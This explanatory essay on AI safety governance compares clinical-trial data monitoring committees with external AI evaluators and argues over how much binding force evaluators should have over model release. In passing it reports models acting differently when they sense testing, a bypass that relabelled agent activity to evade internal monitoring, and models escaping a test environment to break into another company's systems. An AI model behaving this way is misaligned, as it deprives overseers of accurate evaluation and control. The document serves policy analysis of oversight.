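# How much binding force external safety evaluators should have over AI model release

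## What monitoring committees and AI evaluators do, and what "binding" means

External safety evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or examine the company's evidence that the models are safe. Some are government institutes, many are nonprofits and a few are businesses. The developer, the company that trains a model, still decides whether to release it. Medicine has used a comparable arrangement since the 1960s. In many large clinical trials, a small group of independent experts called a data monitoring committee (DMC) reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor, the company or public agency that runs the trial and is responsible for it. Some trials call this committee a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB).

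### Why someone has to look before a trial ends

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patient gets which treatment. Half might get a new heart drug and half a placebo, a dummy pill that looks identical. With enough patients, the two groups will be about the same in age, severity of illness and everything else, so a clear difference in deaths probably comes from the drug. Many trials are also blinded, which means neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes can't affect the care patients get or the symptoms doctors record.

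Blinding also hides harm, because a doctor in a blinded trial will see some patients die but cannot tell whether more are dying in the group that takes the drug. Such trials can run for years. *Monitoring Committees*, a textbook chapter by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, describes early detection as a moral obligation. Investigators cannot wait until the end to learn that a treatment they believed in was hurting people, or that it worked so well that the placebo group should have had it long before.

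So someone must look at the interim results, those collected before the trial ends. The people who run the trial are poorly suited to do it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in its 2006 guidance for trial sponsors that an investigator who knows the early trend might recruit or monitor patients differently. If a sponsor knows the trend, any later change to the trial's design will look like an attempt to steer the result. Outsiders avoid both problems, but even when they do the looking, every extra look at the data raises the chance of mistaking a fluke for an effect.

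### The Greenberg Report and the spread of committees

The modern monitoring committee developed during the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began enrolling patients in 1965. The trial tested five drugs that alter blood fats against a placebo in 8,341 people who had had a heart attack, at 53 clinics. A Policy Board of scientists with no part in the trial advised the National Heart Institute, the US government agency that sponsored it. The Institute was unsure how best to oversee a trial of that size, so in 1967 it commissioned a report from a group led by Bernard Greenberg.

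The Greenberg Report, which was not published in a journal until 1988, recommended a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial, and called such a board "almost essential". It also called for a way to end a trial early if the data answered the question sooner than expected, if the trial plainly could not reach its aims, or if research elsewhere had made it pointless. The Institute was to end a trial only on the recommendation of outside consultants, but nothing in the passages that DeMets and colleagues quote required it to stop when they recommended stopping.

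Until April 1968, the project's investigators received the outcome data as they came in. The Policy Board then recommended withholding the data from them and setting up a Safety Monitoring Committee to review it regularly. By later standards, this committee was not very independent. It included staff from the Institute and the data centre, the chairman of the trial's steering committee, the director of its electrocardiogram laboratory, and only one person from outside the study, a statistician. More outsiders joined later. The committee reported its concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the Institute, and the Institute made the decision.

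Essentially every later multi-centre trial that the Institute funded had a separate committee, according to DeMets and colleagues, and the other US National Institutes of Health built their own systems. Industry was much slower. In 2006 the FDA wrote that few company trials had used committees "until relatively recently". It gave four reasons for the change. More company trials had begun to measure deaths and serious illness. Companies were running joint trials with government agencies, whose policies often required a committee. Scientists had grown warier of biased results, especially when a trial stops early because a drug seems to work. And the ethics boards that approve research at each hospital were worried about patients in trials spread over many sites. The FDA did not list a general legal duty, and its rules required a committee only for certain emergency research without patients'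 consent. Committees spread mostly because funders required them and colleagues expected them, which is relevant to proposals to use the same model for AI.

### One committee meeting

Suppose a company's trial of a heart drug is due for its yearly review. The company and the monitoring committee agreed on a written charter before the trial began, so that nobody could later suspect that the results had shaped the rules. Either side may write the first draft. The charter sets out when the committee meets, in what form it receives the data, who may see interim results, who may attend each part of a meeting, and how to handle conflicts of interest. The committee may have as few as three members. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty, at least one is a statistician, and some committees add an ethicist or a person who has the disease.

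A statistician, preferably one with no other tie to the company, prepares a report in two parts. The open part pools data from all the patients and covers matters like recruitment, drop-outs and late paperwork. The meeting starts with an open session on this material. The company's representatives and senior investigators attend because they know the trial best and can tell the committee about results from other studies, and they leave when the session ends.

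In the closed session, the statistician shows the members the unblinded data, which reveal which treatment each patient received. The printed tables often label the groups only "Group A" and "Group B", and the key is sent separately in case someone loses a copy. The members weigh deaths and side effects against benefits. The trial's plan usually sets numerical boundaries for stopping, but the FDA expects members to use their own judgement about them, since a drug can cross the boundary for benefit just as a new safety concern appears. Members also act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. If a discussion is contentious, they can finish it in an executive session with nobody else present.

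If nothing alarming has turned up, the committee recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It may instead recommend changes, such as excluding a type of patient whom the drug seems to harm, adding a test for toxicity or rewriting the consent form. It may recommend stopping if the drug has already proved effective or done serious harm, if another trial has settled the question, or if the trial is unlikely to show a benefit by continuing, which is called futility. The committee ordinarily gives the company its recommendation without the comparative figures behind it. The FDA says the committee "advises the sponsor", so the company decides what to do, although the regulator can halt a trial on its own authority.

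### What external evaluators of AI do

A developer trains a model by adjusting its many numerical parameters using large amounts of data, and saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Staff may use a version inside the company well before the public can. Release is the last stage, and for several years most outside testing took place then.

The longest-running kind of test measures a model's capabilities, including any dangerous ones. The best-known evaluator of this kind is METR, a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Its tests measure what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to conducting AI research alone. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of them in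 partnership with the developer, but it tested a few models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek models, without the company's involvement.

Alignment tests check whether a model might do things that no human intended. Evaluators at Apollo Research, one of the main organisations in this field, face a problem that has no real counterpart in drug trials, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed was asking. Models tended to answer supposed AI-company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but the visible reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised the person.

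Evaluators also review what a developer has written about its own risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produces a periodic Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August 2026 report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, also drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a threshold is far from calling for its release to be stopped.

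Some evaluators also assess the companies that develop the models. METR's *Updates* report that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies as a whole and was not tied to any release.

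External evaluators now do a considerable amount of this work. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Twelve organisations have formed an AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a letter on the terms that evaluators should work under. Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the forum and its letter in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, and criticises the group's ties to industry.

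According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluators until recently often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a model may have been in use inside the company for a long time, and some of the worst risks arise there. The proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces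 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as covering some internal models, training processes and employees.

AI evaluators differ from clinical trial committees in two ways that affect how much force their judgments should carry. First, a data monitoring committee has seen results that the sponsor has not, so a sponsor who overrules it does so without some of the evidence. An AI evaluator normally knows less than the developer, and Anthropic says the purpose of its programme is to close that gap. Second, a committee's charter follows a familiar pattern, and the regulator may ask to see it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers typically grant outsiders access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication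 of the work.

### Degrees of force

A monitoring committee or AI evaluator with advisory authority can make recommendations, but the sponsor or developer decides. Binding authority lets the committee or evaluator stop or delay that decision without their agreement. Each kind of authority has several levels of strength.

| Degree of force | What happens when the evaluator objects | Who has the last word |
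|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer hears the objection; nobody else need know of it | The developer |
| Published advice | The public can read the objection too | The developer |
| Advice that requires a written answer | The developer must write down what it will do about the objection, or why it will do nothing | The developer |
| Temporary hold | The release waits until the developer meets stated conditions | The developer, once it has met them |
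| Veto by contract | The release cannot go ahead, because the developer agreed beforehand to need the evaluator's consent | The evaluator, for as long as the contract lasts |
| Order by a public authority | A government body forbids or halts the release under the law | The public authority |

AI evaluation began as private advice. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* adds that nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to deploy. A DMC's ordinary recommendations are also private, but the sponsor sets up the committee to act on them.

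Most prominent evaluations have since moved up to published advice, though how much the evaluators can publish varies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, objects to such gaps in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that outsiders who get only a verdict cannot tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic held a veto over publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it.

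A hold can be planned in advance, so that nobody has to overrule anyone. The FDA mentions trials with planned pauses, in which the committee reviews the data before the next group of patients enrols. A similar pause could be scheduled between an AI model's training and its release. A contractual veto is formally stronger but more fragile in practice, because the company it restrains is a party to the contract and may be able to end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes this complaint about the whole embedded arrangement, arguing that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR lacks the government backing those supervisors have. Government orders based on evaluators' findings have been very rare so far. Of 211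 adverse findings that Casper and colleagues traced for the Belfer Center, policymakers had taken up 40, and only one case involved binding action.

Advice can also be binding only if it is clear what it requires. A DMC recommends that a trial continue, be modified or stop, whereas an evaluator's report may give measurements and a judgement that risk is "low". For such a report to halt a release, someone would have to decide in advance which findings count as an objection.

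The central question is what should happen when an external evaluator objects to a release the developer wants to make. One view is that the evaluator should advise and the developer should decide, as sponsors do in clinical trials. Others would also leave the decision to the developer, but require it to respond publicly to the advice and give its reasons. The strictest view is that an objection should be able to stop the release, through a hold, a contractual veto, or an order from a public authority acting on the evaluator's findings.

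## The case for advice only

In clinical trials the sponsor makes the final decision, and regulators in Europe and the United States have said so in writing. The plainest statement comes from the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union. Its *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) states that a committee's recommendations do not bind the sponsor, who has ultimate responsibility for the trial and so must decide whether to follow them. Only the sponsor can stop a study. People who think AI evaluators should only advise can point to a field that has used independent experts for about sixty years, with lives at stake, and has kept them as advisers.

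### What a sponsor owes a committee it overrules

The EMA says a sponsor who rejects advice should still justify and document the decision. If the committee recommended stopping the trial or changing it substantially, the agency "strongly advises", but does not require, the sponsor to tell the regulator and the ethics committees that approved the research.

The agency also says that a committee considering a recommendation to stop should first bring in outside experts and review all the evidence with them in closed session. Recruitment may pause in the meantime. If the committee then recommends stopping and the sponsor's representative disagrees, both sides should make every effort to reconcile their views. The next step is a closed meeting with senior managers who have the power to decide but no part in running the trial. The EMA wants a common decision because, if the trial's doctors received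 two opposing messages, some might withdraw and others might start choosing different patients. If all this fails, the committee "may see no choice" but to ask a regulator or ethics committee to stop the trial.

The EMA kept to the advisory principle when commenters asked for changes. Its *Overview of comments received on 'Draft Questions and answers'* (2021) records a German pharmacology association's request for an exception when the trial's plan had fixed the committee's actions in advance, such as through a rule for stopping early. The agency replied that the committee should preferably remain an adviser even then. It also rejected a request from a consultant, Rita Hattemer-Apostel, that sponsors document their decision after every recommendation, including the ones they accepted.

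The American position is similar but addresses disagreement less. In the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), a committee is advisory "in almost all cases", and the FDA expects to "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a proposed replacement, drops the "almost" and leaves the final decision on stopping to the sponsor without qualification. It omits the European request that a sponsor justify a refusal. The replacement is still a draft, and the FDA's website states that it is neither final nor in effect. Advarra, a company that runs such committees, gave the same status on 31 July in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

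A sponsor is free to reject a committee's advice, but both American texts recommend that it tell the FDA about every safety-related recommendation. When a committee reports an excess of serious side effects, the sponsor must also investigate whether it has to report them to the agency.

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public–private partnership, recommends the most disclosure by sponsors that disagree with their monitoring committees. Under its *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), the sponsor and committee first try to agree, and if they cannot, the sponsor decides. The sponsor then sends its decision, its reasons and the committee's written advice to regulators and ethics boards, which may act on their own assessments. Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues report in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (2017)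 that the proposals came from a survey of 143 people, focus groups with 43 and a meeting of 54 experts. This is good evidence of what the profession believes, but it doesn't test whether advisory committees protect patients better than binding ones would.

### Keeping responsibility in one place

The main argument for advice only is that whoever answers for a decision should make it. US regulations define the sponsor of a drug trial as the person who "takes responsibility for and initiates" it. Suppose a committee with a veto let a trial continue and patients died. The sponsor could blame the committee for not stopping the trial, and the committee could say that it had only seen tables of figures. If the committee can only advise, neither excuse works, because the sponsor chose to continue. Hattemer-Apostel's proposal came from a related worry. She thought routine paperwork would make sponsors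 more aware that the decisions were theirs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes much the same position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which the developer's own staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for deployment. Outside assessors can contribute at either stage, but their work does "not replace" the company's internal safety processes and corporate governance. The report says assessors should offer recommendations to inform the developer's decision. It does not discuss a veto or who would bear the harm if the developer judged wrongly.

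That second omission is serious because "responsible" can mean two things. A developer is responsible in that it makes the decision, but the argument holds only if the developer also answers for the result. Drug sponsors don't suffer the side effects of their drugs either, but they answer for them because other bodies make them. The FDA can halt the trial, can ask for the committee's records once it is over, and eventually decides whether the company may sell the drug. In some EU countries, an ethics committee may also be able to stop a trial. So responsibility in medicine is undivided only between the sponsor and its committee, and a sponsor that overrules that committee must expect a regulator to read the exchange.

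An AI developer is held accountable for only part of the harm its models could cause. Customers can leave and injured people can sue, which gives the developer a reason to prevent harms that are limited and easy to trace. But evaluators test frontier models largely for other kinds of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The victims might never have used the product, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The company would pay nothing for damage beyond that point, while all the income from an early release would go to the company. For risks like these, calling the developer responsible identifies who decided to release the model but gives the developer little reason to decide carefully.

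Defenders of advice only reply, with good reason, that giving evaluators the final say would move the decision from developers, who bear too little responsibility for their mistakes, to organizations that bear almost none. METR, for example, lives on donations and could not compensate the victims of a disaster. Nor would it compensate the public for the benefits lost if it blocked a useful model by mistake.

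This reply works well against letting an evaluator decide everything, but it is less convincing against a narrower power to object. If a release needed the developer's decision and no objection from the evaluator, the developer would still be responsible for every model it released, and the evaluator only for delays. The two could still blame each other after a disaster, but a contract or statute could provide that the lack of an objection is no defence. The argument from responsibility is therefore a sound reason not to let developers hand their decisions to evaluators, but a poor reason to leave developers unchecked, unless somebody else can hold them to account.

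### Judging from part of the evidence

The FDA pointed out in 2006 that monitoring committees don't know everything a sponsor's staff know, such as when problems with data collection have made some of the data unreliable. Calis and colleagues add that committees work from "relatively sparse information", some of it not yet fully checked, and that the consequences of acting on their advice are often irreversible. Once a trial has stopped and the sponsor has learned who received which treatment, nobody can restore the blinding. Even a pause can do lasting damage, because recruitment may never return to its earlier rate. These are reasons for someone with a wider view to consider the advice before acting on it.

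AI developers can make this argument with more force. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. Missing context could easily mislead an evaluator. For example, assessors sometimes test a version of a model with limited safety training to measure its underlying capabilities. That version might give dangerous answers that the safeguards on the released version would block. An evaluator who vetoed the release on that evidence alone could make a mistake that the developer would spot at once.

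But a committee lacks inside knowledge because it has to stay independent of the sponsor, whereas an AI evaluator lacks it largely because the developer restricts what the evaluator can see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", to protect trade secrets and security, and describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve them. A company's case for keeping the decision is weak if it rests on limits the company itself imposed. The argument also gets weaker as evaluators gain access, as they did when Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access".

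Irreversibility also favours binding force in AI. A developer can end a delay whenever the parties settle their disagreement, but it cannot recall a model's parameters once it has published them for anyone to download. This argument for advice only therefore justifies no more than a hearing before an objection takes effect, where the developer can supply whatever the evaluator was missing. If the evaluator still objects after the hearing, its limited view is no longer much of a reason to overrule it.

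### What a veto would do to the evaluator

A committee that can refuse consent can also set conditions for giving it, and by doing so it starts to manage the trial. This is a particular danger in medicine, where the FDA's 2024 draft guidance says a committee's charter should note that the committee has no role in redesigning the trial once it has seen unblinded data. A veto would draw members into bargaining over such changes.

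AI evaluators face a milder version of the problem. Suppose an evaluator blocks a release until the developer repairs a monitoring system. Its staff will probably advise on the repair and later have to judge a system they helped design. Evaluators already do some work of this kind, since the Frontier Model Forum lists designing custom tests for developers and adding capacity at busy times among the uses of outside assessors. Setting the grounds for an objection in advance would leave less to bargain over, but it would not help with a danger nobody had foreseen.

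Liability is harder to assess. Calis and colleagues say that indemnification, meaning protection for members against legal claims, needs thought, but their project did not formally address it, so the question is open even for committees that only advise. A veto would make it more pressing, because a developer might sue over a release the evaluator blocked and victims might sue over one it allowed. A single large lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit. However, a law or contract could shield evaluators who act in good faith, so the liability risk is an argument against creating a veto without such protection.

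Binding power would also increase the pressure on evaluators. Sponsors generally select and pay the members of their committees, and the FDA accepts that such committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". A company would choose its evaluators more warily if they could block months of sales, and it would lobby them harder. This is probably true, but it's awkward for defenders of advice only, since it implies that companies leave advisers alone partly because they can ignore them.

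A more practical objection is the shortage of evaluators. METR staff have said that the organisation could not promise thorough evaluations of all the leading companies' models at short notice. If every release needed an evaluator's consent, models might wait for reasons unrelated to safety. Letting a release proceed unless the evaluator objects by a deadline would mostly solve this, provided the evaluator got access early enough to do the work.

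### Speaking freely and declining to certify

People may be franker when they only give advice. An adviser who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model is dangerous can say so and let the developer weigh it. With a veto, the same adviser has to decide whether one in five is enough to block a product, and may keep quiet about doubts that don't seem to justify blocking it. Committee practice allows for such uncertainty. Calis and colleagues discourage voting and allow a committee to report lasting disagreements without naming who held each view.

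The argument is plausible, but it rests on general ideas about how people behave, not on comparisons of committees with and without power. The opposite effect is also plausible, since advisers who expect a company to overrule them may exaggerate or stop trying. Monitoring committees also owe much of their frankness to confidentiality. AI evaluators increasingly publish their findings, so they have lost some of that protection without gaining any power in return. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason to soften their criticism whether or not they hold a veto.

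Some people cite METR's caution about its role as support for limiting evaluators to advice. METR wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role* partly to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something were badly wrong. Its staff did not want METR's name to make companies look safer than anyone had shown them to be. A veto would add to that risk, since the public could assume METR had approved every release it did not block.

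Yet METR was keen to try auditing, and explained that it had lacked the access to do a proper evaluation. Its staff later said that METR was held back more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise. An evaluator that declines to certify a model as safe could also still have the power to stop its release. Certifying a model would require ruling out every serious danger, including those the evaluator's tests cannot detect, whereas objecting requires good evidence of only one.

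## The case for advice that must be answered in public

Under the middle position, the developer still decides whether to release a model but must answer the evaluator's advice in writing, and outsiders can read both the advice and the answer. CTTI's recommendation for clinical trials is similar, but relies on regulators and ethics boards to read the answer. AI has few regulators that could do this, so the proposal leaves much of that reading to the public.

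Companies do not reliably answer published advice. Casper and colleagues collected reports for the Belfer Center that contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, 179 of which met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but customers and officials cannot tell when companies have no duty to answer.

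### From finding to published answer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) sets out most of the necessary procedure. It is meant for evaluators who work inside a developer and review how it uses AI internally, but the same steps would suit a model release.

They cite a flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring.

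Suppose an evaluator found a similar flaw in the safeguards of a model about to go on sale, and advised the developer to fix it first. The evaluator would write up the flaw, the evidence and the recommendation, and show the developer a draft. The developer could remove sensitive details, but Charnock and colleagues would narrowly limit what counts. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

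The developer would then have a fixed time to reply, with a named senior employee accountable for the reply. It could accept the advice and give a date for the repair, or refuse and give its reasons. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report publicly at least every quarter, but a company could easily release a model between two reports. For advice about a release, the reply would therefore have to be due before the release date. This creates a small hold on the release, which the developer can end at any time by replying.

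If the developer's answer left a serious concern unresolved, the evaluator would take it to the board of directors or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The evaluator would then publish a report listing the recommendations still outstanding, and the developer would publish one stating which of them it intended to adopt and how, with regular updates on progress. Charnock and colleagues also propose that, as this process matures, particularly serious concerns should go to a government body when everything else has failed.

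### The evaluators' open letter and AEF-1

This procedure fails if the developer can control what the evaluator writes. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is an attempt to prevent that. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Transluce's *Governance* page gives a later total of more than 200. The signatories set five minimum conditions for frontier AI companies:

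1. Use independent evaluators. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to share where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Let evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the board promptly and without a filter. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
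4. Do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and support funding arrangements that would survive them.
5. Give evaluators the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions protect the evaluator, but none of them requires the developer to reply. A developer could meet all five and still say nothing when an evaluator publishes a damning report. The follow-up report that Charnock and colleagues propose would close that gap.

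The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms. The forum issued this standard and checklist, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. Its main requirements cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write the standard and has explained how it applies these requirements.

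SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters. If its access was too limited to judge some danger, it says so in its public report. It chooses its own methods, controls the write-up and lists the tests, tools and settings it used. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes the model look bad. Readers need the details of access and methods to know how far to trust a finding, since "we found no serious problem" means little if the evaluator could test only a heavily filtered version.

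AEF-1 has gaps of its own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman says this happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, when one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. The forum could fix this with a couple of extra questions, but until it does, a completed checklist is weak evidence of independence.

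### Evidence before audits

Auditors check what a company does against a standard. Accounting has detailed standards, but Cotra argues that there is no equivalent for the risk of losing control of AI. Most of AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might start improving themselves much faster.

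Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could judge the reasoning for themselves.

Cotra expects companies to learn from one another this way, since legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Outside scientists could also join the debate over standards. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than company employees from going faster, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Her example is METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR published an appendix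 on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

Cotra's argument suits the middle position well. Without a shared standard, a veto would replace the developer's view of acceptable risk with the evaluator's, and outsiders would have no agreed way to tell which was better. Publishing both views at least lets other people compare them. But Cotra also expects the industry to need shared standards, enforced uniformly and internationally, so her case for publishing first is a poor reason to rule out binding force later.

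Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors should start checking companies' claims now. Publication alone cannot justify trust, they say, because many important details are rightly confidential and need expert interpretation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes testing whether specific safety claims are true.

Much of that work doesn't require a settled science. If a developer says it monitors all its agents' activity, an evaluator can check, and such a check can produce results like METR's discovery at Anthropic. Cotra's argument is stronger when the developer claims that the monitoring makes a model safe enough. An evaluator can reasonably demand a public answer on that too, but it would struggle to justify a veto when nobody has agreed what "enough" means.

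### What "comply or explain" has produced

Company law has included a similar duty for decades. In 1992 the Cadbury Report set out a code for running British companies, including a provision to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. A listed company could depart from the code if it gave its reasons, an arrangement that became known as "comply or explain". According to Board Agenda, more than 50 countries have imitated the code. "Comply or explain" is attractive because it is flexible, and a rule that suits most companies may be wrong for a few.

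The explanations have often been poor. In a 2009 study of EU member states, RiskMetrics found that regulators, companies and investors overwhelmingly supported the principle but widely agreed that it was not working properly. Only a quarter of respondents thought the explanations were good enough. Board Agenda reports that critics call them "perfunctory" and "incomplete".

One cause is that the rules required an explanation without specifying its content. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, observed that British companies had no regulations on this point, so shareholders had to judge the explanations for themselves. Shrives and Brennan devised seven characteristics for assessing explanations from large listed companies. In 2021, almost three decades after the Cadbury Report, the UK's Financial Reporting Council was still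 teaching companies how to explain non-compliance, in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*.

Good explanations can also go unrewarded. Mazars' *Corporate Governance across the EU* describes shareholders and their voting advisers as preferring plain compliance to a well-argued exception. Companies then treat the governance code as a list of boxes to tick. If the public treated every rejection of an evaluator's advice as a scandal, AI developers might follow mistaken advice or press evaluators not to make recommendations.

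AI evaluation has one advantage over these codes, because the developer would be answering a specific finding by an evaluator who understands the problem and can publicly call the answer evasive, whereas a company that departs from a governance code usually describes the departure itself. But the developer's lawyers would have good reason to keep the answer vague. Charnock and colleagues warn that documents shared with evaluators may have to be disclosed in legal proceedings, and a published admission that the company knew of a danger would be even easier for an opponent to use.

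The duty to answer should therefore specify what an answer contains, so that a bland refusal would be visibly incomplete. At a minimum, the developer should state whether it accepts the finding, what it will do and by when, and, if it refuses, what evidence would change its mind.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* explains that reports on biological risks may increase those risks by drawing attention to ways of misusing AI. Publishing test questions is also a problem because developers might train models on them and spoil the test. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private for this reason.

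Evaluators can usually deal with both problems by withholding part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of reporting, and Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators. The public could still learn that an evaluator had recommended stronger biological safeguards and that the developer had refused, without seeing the experiment behind the advice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers notice what is missing.

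The greater danger is that a developer will call embarrassing evidence sensitive. Even the open letter allows redaction to protect intellectual property, which could cover most of what happens inside an AI company. An evaluator could alert readers by stating that the missing material matters, but they would still have to trust the evaluator's account of what it showed.

### Choosing a gentler evaluator

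A duty to answer criticism makes it more burdensome for developers, which gives them another reason to choose evaluators who criticise less, and most are free to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

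Supporters of the middle position would reply that published evidence exposes lazy evaluators, and that several lenient organisations are harder to find than one. Both points help, but readers cannot compare a gentle report with the harsher one a rejected evaluator would have written. Members of the evaluators' forum also have overlapping staff and funders, according to Bak-Coleman, so hiring several of them might bring less variety than it seems. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. These would do more than publicity to prevent the problem, provided developers could not opt out.

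### When nobody reacts

Having to answer in public constrains a developer only if someone with influence over it cares about the answer. Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against its directors. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm don't have that vote, and investors may gain from the release. Customers may also keep buying a useful product if the danger is mainly to other people. Apollo Research, which strongly supports embedded evaluation, concedes that it "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

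A few well-placed readers could make a difference even if most people ignored the exchange. Employees might object to releasing a model if the company's published reasons were weak, and directors would know that their decision was on record. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules and settle how insurance covers AI risks. Government buyers and insurers would then have a financial reason to read the exchange closely, and a developer might lose a contract by answering badly.

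The pressure of having to answer in public works best on a company that expects to lose more from a bad answer than it would gain from the release. When the gain is larger, the company can meet every requirement of the procedure by replying promptly and in detail that it has considered the evidence, disagrees, and will release the model anyway.

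## The case for a power to stop a release

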